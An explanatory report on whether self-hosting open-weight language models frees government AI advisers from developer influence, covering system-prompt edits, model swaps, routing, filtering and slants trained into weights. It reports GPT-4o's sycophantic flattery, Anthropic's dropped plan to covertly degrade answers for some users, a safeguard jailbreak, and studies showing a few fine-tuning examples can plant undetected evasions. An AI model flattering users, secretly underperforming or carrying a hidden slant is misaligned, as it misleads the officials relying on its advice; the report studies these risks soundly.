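# Self-hosted open-weight models as advisers independent of their developers

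## Running an AI adviser on one's own computers

Governments and firms increasingly consult large language models, AI systems that answer in ordinary text. Most buy access from the company that made the model, but some run a copy on computers they control, a practice known as self-hosting. They usually do this for privacy, but another reason is concern that the developer could steer the model's advice. An AI that does exactly what a leader asks also carries out the leader's mistakes. A minister who asks for a plan to freeze rents gets one, whether or not a freeze would help tenants. One proposal is therefore to use AI advisers that improve a leader's judgment before the leader acts, for example by questioning a premise or raising an option that nobody had considered. Such an adviser is less valuable if one developer can steer it. The minister's decisions would then reflect the company's interests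 instead of the minister's own errors, and if many ministries and firms consulted the same model, they would all get advice with the same bias.

One way to address that worry is to download a public model and run it in-house. How well this works depends on where the model's advice comes from.

### What goes into an answer

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Modern models have tens or even hundreds of billions of weights, according to *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research institute TNO for the Dutch interior ministry. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across huge collections of web pages, forum posts, articles and scanned books, and so acquires a command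 of language and considerable knowledge of the world. In post-training, the developer teaches it what counts as a desirable answer, using human ratings and sample questions with approved answers. The developer influences the model at both stages, first by selecting the texts and then by choosing which answers to reward.

A model learns nothing new while in use, as van der Weide and colleagues point out; it only applies what it learned in training. A stored copy will therefore answer from the same weights next year as today, unless somebody trains it further. Users can do this themselves with a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

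A model's advice can change even when its weights stay the same, because the system prompt, retrieved documents and filters also shape its answers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the operator places before the user's question. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen database for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Filters may block a question before the model receives it or rewrite the model's answer before the user sees it.

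Suppose a finance minister asks whether to raise fuel duty. The model's weights encode what it learned in training about taxes, including how favourably to describe them. The system prompt may contain an instruction to take the coalition agreement as given. The database may contain the treasury's own forecasts but none of its critics' work, and a filter may remove any paragraph that names a political party. Any one of these can change the advice on its own, and the minister sees only the final text. It is also hard to find the cause by comparing two answers, because a model often answers the same question differently.

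The table sets out who decides each ingredient under the two main arrangements.

| Ingredient | Closed model, used as a service | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, who can replace them at any time | The developer until the download; after that the user, who can fine-tune them or leave them alone |
| System prompt | The developer, with room for the customer's own instructions | The user's technical staff |
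| Documents | The customer, plus any search tool the developer supplies | The user |
| Filters | The developer, with room for the customer's additions | The user's technical staff |

The arrangement in the right-hand column gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the machines. For example, the Dutch government's IT provider, SSC-ICT, has an AI service whose internal guide, *Overzicht vlam.ai* (2025), lists input filters and standard prompts among the features that SSC-ICT's team planned to add. The same team chooses the underlying model and replaces it when it sees fit. Self-hosting moves these decisions away from the developer, though not necessarily to the person who asks for advice.

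### Open, closed and in between

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only as a service. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and code may stay secret. A fully open-source model comes with the data and code as well. Suppliers largely choose their own labels, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that most models sold as "open-source" are in practice open-weight. The difference matters to a buyer who fears a slant, a systematic tilt in what a model says, plays down or leaves out on some subject. Without the training data, outsiders can test how a model behaves, but they can't check what it was trained on and must guess why it behaves that way.

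Lu and colleagues arrange a government's options by how much control each gives. Plain service access gives the least. The government pays by volume and needs almost no hardware, but sends its data outside its own network. A vendor may also sell a dedicated copy that does not change version without warning, sometimes in a cloud the government has approved. A government gets more control by adapting public weights with its own material, and it keeps full control of the adapted version. It gets the most by training a model from scratch and deciding for itself what values and knowledge go in, but the computing power, data and engineers required can be prohibitive.

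Whether a model's weights are public and where the model runs are separate matters, though official talk of "sovereign" AI tends to treat them as one. A customer can rent a model by the French company Mistral AI through Microsoft's Azure platform, and van der Weide and colleagues observe that the model is then European but the platform American. Some vendors, conversely, license models to run on a government's own computers without publishing the weights.

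### Two kinds of influence

A developer can affect a model's advice in two ways. *Later influence* is anything the developer can do to change, watch or stop the advice after the user has obtained the model. For example, the provider of a closed service can retrain the model, edit the system prompt, read the questions or withdraw the service. *Inherited influence* consists of the values, slants and omissions that training put into the weights, which every copy carries.

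Self-hosting is meant to end the first, but it does nothing by itself about the second, because the downloaded weights carry it. The developer's training still influences every answer, which leaves open what independence from the developer means.

Self-hosting is a strong defence against influence that a developer tries to exert after releasing a model, but close to none against bias trained in beforehand. A government might expect a dispute with a foreign AI company next year over a tax or a contract. To bias the model's advice about that dispute, the company would ordinarily need to influence the model later, because the weights date from before the dispute began. (Behaviour planted in advance to appear only under certain conditions would be an exception.) Another government might worry about a long-standing position, such as the view that the developer's home country holds on a disputed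 border. The developer can train the model to take that position before release, and the government's copy will repeat it for as long as anyone runs it, without the developer needing further access.

### What governments run today

Several governments already host models in their own data centres, or come near to it. One of the larger projects is the Dutch vlam-chat. Eight ministries pledged to adopt it for an initial group of about 26,500 civil servants, according to Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025), though that figure does not measure actual use. The service was to run in a government data centre and help with writing, summarising and translation. In October 2025 it used Mistral Medium 3.1. SSC-ICT states that its team neither develops nor retrains models, so whatever Mistral's training put into the weights reaches Dutch officials unaltered.

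*Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reported that by June 2026 SSC-ICT was supplying vlam-chat to five ministries besides its own, while a broad rollout still awaited risk analyses and security procedures. In a survey of 285 users, 82% said they used it at least weekly and 77% noticed that it saved them time. SSC-ICT had described vlam-chat as a safe place for confidential material, but Monterie reported that officials were not to put confidential or privacy-sensitive information into it, which would rule out most questions of strategy and so limit its use as an adviser.

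Austria began to roll out its equivalent, GovGPT, on 20 July 2026, starting with the Federal Chancellery. The official announcement, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), promises that the Federal Computing Centre will process all questions and documents on its own infrastructure, pass no data to third parties and use none for training. Staff can use GovGPT to draft texts, summarise long documents, query their own document collections and produce ideas and "first analyses". The stated aim is to support more than 180,000 federal employees. News.at's *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* (2026) gives a figure of 250,000 public employees by the end of the year, and adds that GovGPT currently relies on Mistral's AI but is designed so that the government can change supplier. The independence is deliberately selective, since the cabinet paper behind the programme, Bundeskanzleramt's *Public AI Initiative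 zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026), allows ministries to use cloud AI for data not covered by a duty of secrecy.

*read_it* (2026), the magazine of the Austrian computing centre BRZ, describes a more sensitive planned use of the same infrastructure, a tool for answering parliamentary questions. An official uploads the question as a PDF, and the model drafts a reply from documents the ministry supplies, listing its sources for each point. The official then edits the draft and decides the final wording. Even so, a slant or omission in the draft could affect what the government tells parliament and do some harm, particularly if the official is in a hurry.

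Britain's Department for Business and Trade also calls its models self-hosted, but they run on Amazon's computers. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, describes open models running on Amazon's SageMaker service, inside a private network that the department has cut off from the public internet. This arrangement limits the model developer's involvement but leaves the department dependent on Amazon. Fifteen people took part in the first trial. The department had identified uses such as sorting the articles of trade agreements by topic, analysing replies to consultations and gauging sentiment in parliamentary debates.

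The Swiss canton of Ticino has gone further than the others in openness. It decided to switch its translation tool from Mixtral, an open-weight Mistral model, to Apertus, a fully open-source model from Swiss public institutions. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company fine-tuned the smaller, 8-billion-weight version of Apertus on translation examples. This raised its score on the company's own benchmark from 90% to 94%, compared with 92% for the untuned 70-billion-weight version. The canton runs the tool in its own data centre and planned a first test with about 100 employees. Its head of systems cited the public training data as an important reason for the switch.

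Only Ukraine's permit service, ePermit, has a model recommend an official decision. Ukrainian rules require AI in public services to run in a closed environment, without calls to outside services, so the economy ministry installed two open-weight models in a Ukrainian data centre. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reads the scanned documents. Google's Gemma 3 then checks the application against the requirements and recommends that the official issue the licence, reject the application or review it by hand. When Google DeepMind published *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process*, the service handled only veterinary licences this way. That account is a showcase on the developer's own website, so its praise for Gemma's accuracy deserves some caution. The ministry logs the model's inputs and outputs, so it can check that accuracy itself.

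Most of this work is clerical. The models translate, summarise, sort and draft, and even the Ukrainian system applies fixed requirements to a form. Few publicly described deployments give strategic advice, where a developer's influence would be most dangerous, and none of these five does so as its main task. They show that a government can run a useful model in-house, but they offer almost no evidence on whether its advice would be impartial on a contested question, because hardly anyone has yet asked these systems for such advice.

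### How much control open weights give

In July 2026 many firms signed a letter to American policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights "give customers greater control" by letting them keep charge of their data, test and adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like and avoid dependence on a single provider. The signers also ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They have a commercial stake in the argument. Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI release open-weight models, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips they run on, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out the computers, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back companies that build on them.

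The claim holds up fairly well on its own terms. Ticino could replace one model with another and fine-tune the new one, which no provider of a closed service is obliged to allow. The letter also acknowledges that developers lose control of a model after release: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." It lists this as a risk because of possible misuse, but a cautious government would want an adviser that its developer cannot control. However, the customer control that the letter describes covers only data, adaptation and the choice of supplier. The letter does not discuss the views that a model brings from its training, so a customer with all of these freedoms could still receive slanted advice.

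James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is more guarded about the whole market for "sovereign" AI. In the institute's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), he argues that sovereignty "isn't binary" and that governments should adjust their dependence on others, since most cannot eliminate it. He and his colleagues found that few of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI were fully domestic, and most still relied on Nvidia chips, American cloud partners or foreign-built models.

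That fits the five deployments, each of which depends on someone. But some dependencies affect the impartiality of advice far more than others. A chip maker can refuse to sell more processors, but it has little practical control over how a model describes a border dispute. The company that trained the model has already influenced that description. A government that wants honest advice may therefore have to worry less about where its hardware came from, and more about who trained its model, than a government mainly concerned with security of supply.

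## Which kinds of developer control end when the weights are copied

When a customer uses a closed model as a service, the developer or its partners run the computers that answer each question. The developer can therefore edit the system prompt, put a different model behind the same name, send some questions to another model, filter what goes in or comes out, read and keep the questions, turn a customer away, or withdraw the model. All these forms of later influence require access to the machine that runs the model, so the developer loses them when a customer runs a copy in-house. How much this matters depends on whether developers actually use these controls and whether a customer would notice.

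### Rewriting the instructions

The system prompt is the easiest thing for a developer to change because it is ordinary text. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new version applies to every user's next question. At least three incidents in 2025 involved changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

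In February, users found that a new instruction had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to harmless, unrelated questions. Gizmodo quoted xAI's explanation that somebody had altered the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". VentureBeat noted at the time that xAI had not said who did it or exactly what had changed.

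The July incident was worse. xAI blamed it on a software update late on 7 July that gave Grok outdated instructions, according to the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok was told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. It praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks until xAI switched it off, 16 hours after the update. xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, the update would not have changed the answers of a copy of the same weights running elsewhere with its own prompt.

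xAI had reason to prefer this explanation, since a bad instruction is easier to fix and to excuse than a bad model. But a test by the New York Times supports the general point that a few lines of text can shift a model's politics. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Under the prompt of 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. On abortion and discrimination Grok still leaned left, which suggests that training limits what an instruction can do. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

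Users spotted the crude changes within hours. To measure the steadier drift, reporters needed a fixed list of questions and a collection of old prompts, and they could do it partly because xAI had started publishing its prompts after the May incident. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the published history omitted the line about political correctness that xAI had blamed. A finance ministry using a closed service would usually have no such record, and an instruction to play down one tax option would not produce answers outrageous enough to attract attention.

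The developer's prompt stays on the developer's servers when someone downloads the weights, and the user's own staff write a new one. Some open-weight models come with a formatting template that inserts a short default prompt if staff don't write one, but the template is plain text, so they can read and change it.

### Changing the model behind the name

The developer decides which weights a name such as GPT-4o refers to. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates under the same name, each with new post-training. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. An adviser with that fault would praise a minister's rent freeze when it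 should question the policy.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, without an announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. The problem was plain by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within a week the company had changed the model twice and the system prompt once,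 without giving users a say.

Business customers can often avoid such surprises by requesting a specific dated version, for as long as the developer keeps it available. A self-hosted copy stays the same without such an arrangement, but so do its flaws. If a ministry had somehow stored the April version, the model would have kept flattering its users until someone in the ministry noticed the problem.

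### Sending questions to another model

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and use a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request, to divert some requests away from it. The American developer Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users see a message when this happens. Anthropic said it happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

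The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had planned to invisibly degrade the model's performance for people trying to train competing AI models. After researchers protested, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, so it takes time to build, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner.

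That reasoning would apply equally to a developer with worse motives, and the customer would have little chance of catching it, because an answer from a weaker model looks like any other disappointing answer. A self-hosted system sends questions to a second model only if the user's own staff have set this up.

### Filtering questions and answers

Filters work outside the model. Chinese chat services provide unusually good evidence of how developers use them, because Chinese rules require providers to keep forbidden content out of answers, and training alone can't guarantee that.

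In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues identified where five services block content. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls. In March 2025 they put these to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times over. They also decrypted the traffic between the service and the user's browser, which revealed text that the service had sent but the page had hidden.

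All five services blocked some questions before the model answered and some answers during or after generation, and three also blocked after a web search returned results. When the researchers asked who leads China, the Qwen service sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. Of the 240 question-and-language combinations, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Four services blocked the same questions at the input stage every time. Answer blocking was erratic because it depended on what the model wrote in each trial. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked, only 29 had one blocked in all five trials.

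Some of these blocks are obvious to the user and others are disguised. Baidu-Chat sometimes showed only the first word or two of an answer. DeepSeek's input block looked just like a refusal by the model itself, and the researchers could tell the two apart only from the network traffic.

This layer no longer applies when a user downloads a model and runs it themselves. DeepSeek is the clearest example, because the weights of the model behind its service, DeepSeek-V3, were public. About 62% of that service's blocks came after the model had begun to answer, and the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as the unblocked ones. Anyone running DeepSeek-V3 in-house could have read answers of that kind in full. Those answers could still have been slanted by the model's training, a possibility the study did not examine.

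### Reading and keeping the questions

A service has to receive a question in readable form to answer it. Policy and contract govern what happens to the question afterwards, and the customer has almost no way to check. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customers' data, saying it needed the records to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. It would not use them to train new models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report by DeepLearning.AI. Forrester warned that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new business safeguards that Anthropic said could protect customers as effectively as keeping no data at all, while still letting the company act against malicious use.

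Anthropic announced both changes, so customers knew of them. But in about three months, the company twice changed a policy that a ministry's secrecy might depend on.

Reading a customer's questions makes a developer's other controls more effective, though it does not itself alter the advice. A government's questions reveal which options it is considering and how far it has got. A developer with an interest in the outcome would know when to intervene and on what subject, and could intervene for that customer alone, which outsiders would be unlikely to discover. A developer that never sees the questions can influence the advice only in advance and in general terms.

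### Refusing customers and withdrawing the model

Developers also choose whom to serve. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Customers who are refused access know it immediately, but can do little except use another provider.

Withdrawing a model affects everyone who already depends on it, as happened with both models soon after Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order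 came from the Commerce Department and was based on export controls. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Officials feared that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws.

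According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans to back their own companies, such as Mistral.

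Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the release of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, a figure from Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to check whether any of their software called the suspended models indirectly, since they could depend on one without realising it.

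The episode shows that a developer's government can act through the developer, even against the developer's wishes, and can change what a model will do as well as who may use it. Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly different product. According to Bove, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. All this concerned cybersecurity, and nothing suggests that officials changed the model's political or economic advice. A foreign ministry might still reasonably worry that officials could use the same influence for other purposes.

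By August, Claude's system prompt also covered the dispute. In the text that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic tells Claude about the suspension, which happened after Claude's training data ended, and asks for an accurate account without personal opinions. The instruction is fair, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and Claude had no information on the subject in its weights.

No comparable order could have switched off a copy of an open-weight model on a server in London or Paris. The developer's government could stop further downloads or forbid the release of the next version, but the existing copy would keep working. A licence might still prohibit certain uses, though the developer would have to enforce it in court.

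### What can still reach the copy

Downloading the weights ends outside access to the model only if no other part of the system gives access to the developer or somebody else. Most often, that access comes through a rented computer. A third party that runs an open-weight model for its customers can edit prompts, filter answers, keep records or substitute a cheaper compressed version, much as the developer could. A customer that rents bare computing power and installs the model itself, as Britain's Department for Business and Trade does on Amazon's service, is better protected, because the cloud company would have to tamper with the customer's own system to do the same. Either kind of host can still shut down the service, and its government can order it to. The host may care less than the developer about how the model describes AI regulation, but it has its own interests.

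An in-house model is also exposed to outsiders when it searches the web. Its search terms may reveal the question, and the search company decides which pages come back first. If those pages favour one side of the argument over fuel duty, the advice will probably favour it too, even though the weights haven't changed. When the search tool belongs to the model's developer, the developer regains some influence over the model after the weights are copied. Ukraine's rule against calls to outside services prevents this, but it leaves the model without recent news unless staff load it.

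The software around the model also needs attention, because it may contact outsiders even when it runs on the user's own server. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, by default sends its maintainers anonymous statistics about hardware and configuration, which are harmless for most purposes. Some models come with their own program code, which the loading software can fetch from a public website and run. Unless staff lock the version, a restart may fetch code that the developer has since changed. Files in some older weight formats can run commands when a program opens them, so cautious operators prefer safetensors, a format designed to store only the numbers and their labels. Staff can deal with most of these risks by reading the code, locking its version and blocking outgoing connections.

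Chip makers have less control. They can refuse new sales and stop updating the software that operates their processors, but processors already installed keep running.

### Checking that the file has not changed

An owner who keeps a copy for years can easily check that nobody has altered it by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the hash of the first.

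After the download, staff compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. They store the hash where people with access to the model files can't edit it, and check the file against it each time before they load the model. If the hashes match, the file hasn't changed since the download. The comparison with the published hash is only as reliable as the source of that hash, because an attacker who controlled the download page could replace both the file and the hash.

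A hash identifies the exact bits in a file but does not show how the model behaves. If the original model was slanted, a matching hash confirms that the copy has the same slant. The check covers only the file, so the system prompt, the document collection and the surrounding software need separate checks. It is also much less useful on a third party's computers, where the host can show the customer the right hash but answer questions with a different model.

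The table shows who holds each control in four arrangements. The last three columns apply only to open-weight models. A closed model that a customer buys through a cloud company belongs in the first column, because its developer can still withdraw it.

| Control | Developer's service | Third-party host | Own servers, online | Own servers, cut off from networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Developer | Host | Own staff | Own staff |
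| Replacing the model | Developer | Host | Own staff, unless software fetches new versions by itself | Own staff |
| Sending questions to another model | Developer | Host | Own staff | Own staff, among in-house models only |
| Filtering questions and answers | Developer | Host | Own staff; search companies also select what the model reads | Own staff |
| Reading and keeping questions | Developer | Host | Own staff; outside tools see whatever the system sends them | Own staff |
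| Refusing a customer | Developer | Host | No outsider, for the copy already held | No outsider, for the copy already held |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer, or its government through it | Host, or its government through it | No outsider, though outside tools may stop working | No outsider |
| Slants already in the weights | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer, unless the owner retrains the model | Set by the developer, unless the owner retrains the model |

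## Slants and omissions that stay in the weights

Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 model on their own computers avoids the filters on DeepSeek's website. But the model will still answer many questions about Taiwan by saying that the island has always belonged to China, because that answer comes from the weights. This inherited influence is easy to spot, but many others are not, and American and European models have them too.

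### How values get into the weights

Each time the model predicts a word in pretraining, software adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that came next in the text more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model reproduces the patterns in its texts, including their opinions. If most texts about a disputed island use one country's name for it, the model will tend to use that name too. The developer can filter out some texts and repeat others, but can only choose from what exists. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) point out that decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese online text, so models trained on that text have gaps in their knowledge.

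Post-training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer the developer rewards. A developer can instil a political position this way deliberately or by accident, for example if the people who rate the answers share an opinion and rate answers as more helpful when they agree with it.

Chinese developers have a legal reason to build slants and omissions into their models deliberately. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis from a Bratislava research institute, describes the test a company must pass before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. These rules cover public services, but a company that trains a model to pass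 may then publish the same weights.

Very little training can instil such behaviour. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's evasive replies about Taiwan. The model then evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores stayed close to those of a model trained without the 30 replies, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have had no warning.

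In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) investigated which stage of training does more to shape a model's attitudes to countries. They ran seven families of open-weight models on their own hardware and compared each developer's base model, which has usually had only pretraining, with the finished chat model. They gave each model invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing one country to the probability of choosing the other. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the first country.

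The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. All three Western families moved away from China and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With only seven families, this pattern could be chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't bring out, and that they can't tell whether any developer intended the shift.

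Whichever stage a slant comes from, it is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of tax law. There is no separate list of opinions that a user could leave out of the download or delete afterwards.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

*R1dacted* is a detailed study of a slant in R1's published weights. Naseh and colleagues collected questions on topics that Chinese censors suppress, some from Reddit and Twitter and others written by GPT-4o. They discarded any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, because most developers would want a model to refuse those. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 evaded. R1 refused only 2.7% of these, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the evasions. It answered the other 97.3% with stock statements favourable to China, without the step-by-step reasoning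 it normally writes first.

The researchers selected these questions because they produced evasions, so the collection can't show how often R1 evades sensitive questions in general. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 evaded all 30 on 66 of the topics. They also translated the original collection, and R1 evaded 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

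The researchers saw no sign of this censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. Governments mostly use their in-house models for this kind of work, so R1 might do well in a trial and still mislead a minister who asked it a direct question.

Other models from the same developer behaved differently. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used through Microsoft's Azure, evaded 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek also made six smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, using about 800,000 samples to train existing Qwen and Llama models. These six evaded only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions. Since 30 examples were enough to pass on the habit in the Taiwan experiment, DeepSeek's samples probably contained few evasions. But the researchers looked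 only for refusals and stock replies, so they could have missed a subtler slant in the distilled models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released that November. CAISI found that Kimi, when questioned in Chinese, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, a rate similar to that of a later version of DeepSeek's R1. Kimi agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with the September results because CAISI had added questions.

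CAISI did not say in either announcement whether it ran the weights itself or used a hosted service, so some of the censorship could have come from filters. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as showing that "American AI dominates". It tested only for Chinese narratives, so its results cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's.

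CEIAS's tests of hosted models suggest that the problem can extend to questions that don't mention China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The hosts may add their own system prompts, and CEIAS cautions that the models might behave differently when run locally.

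### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

A slanted model may refuse a question, repeat an official position as fact, describe similar events in different terms or leave something out. A refusal is obvious, and the user can ask somebody else. Official positions often come in set phrases, such as "win-win cooperation", that a well-informed reader will recognise. Slanted framing is harder to notice. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls one country's military action a "security operation" and another's an "invasion". A careful reader can still notice the loaded word and question it.

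A reader can check every sentence of a model's answer, find no error, and still miss an omission. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. To notice the gap, a reader must already know what is missing, and people often consult an adviser because they don't know. Suppose a minister asks how to cut the ministry's spending on AI, and the model has learned not to suggest buying from its developer's competitors. If it gave five sensible options, the minister would choose among them without knowing of a sixth.

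Omissions are also hard to count. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. Shorter answers are consistent with omission, but length is a crude measure of it. The nine models included closed services such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, so filters may explain some of the differences.

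*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, distinguishes censorship from "information guidance", the Chinese policy of also curating what people do get to read. The researchers tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this guidance. It persisted even in versions that other developers had modified to stop refusals. The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common the guidance is.

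Some slants are unrelated to any government's official line. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, gave DeepSeek more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of models that earlier studies had identified as prone to escalation. A defence ministry that tested a model only on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square would miss this slant, which could do more harm in a crisis than a refusal to discuss 1989.

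### Measuring a slant with paired questions

A paired-question test can detect many of these slants. The tester writes two versions of a question that differ only in the country or company they name, and scores both answers on the same scale. If the facts are the same, the scores should match, so a consistent difference is evidence of a slant.

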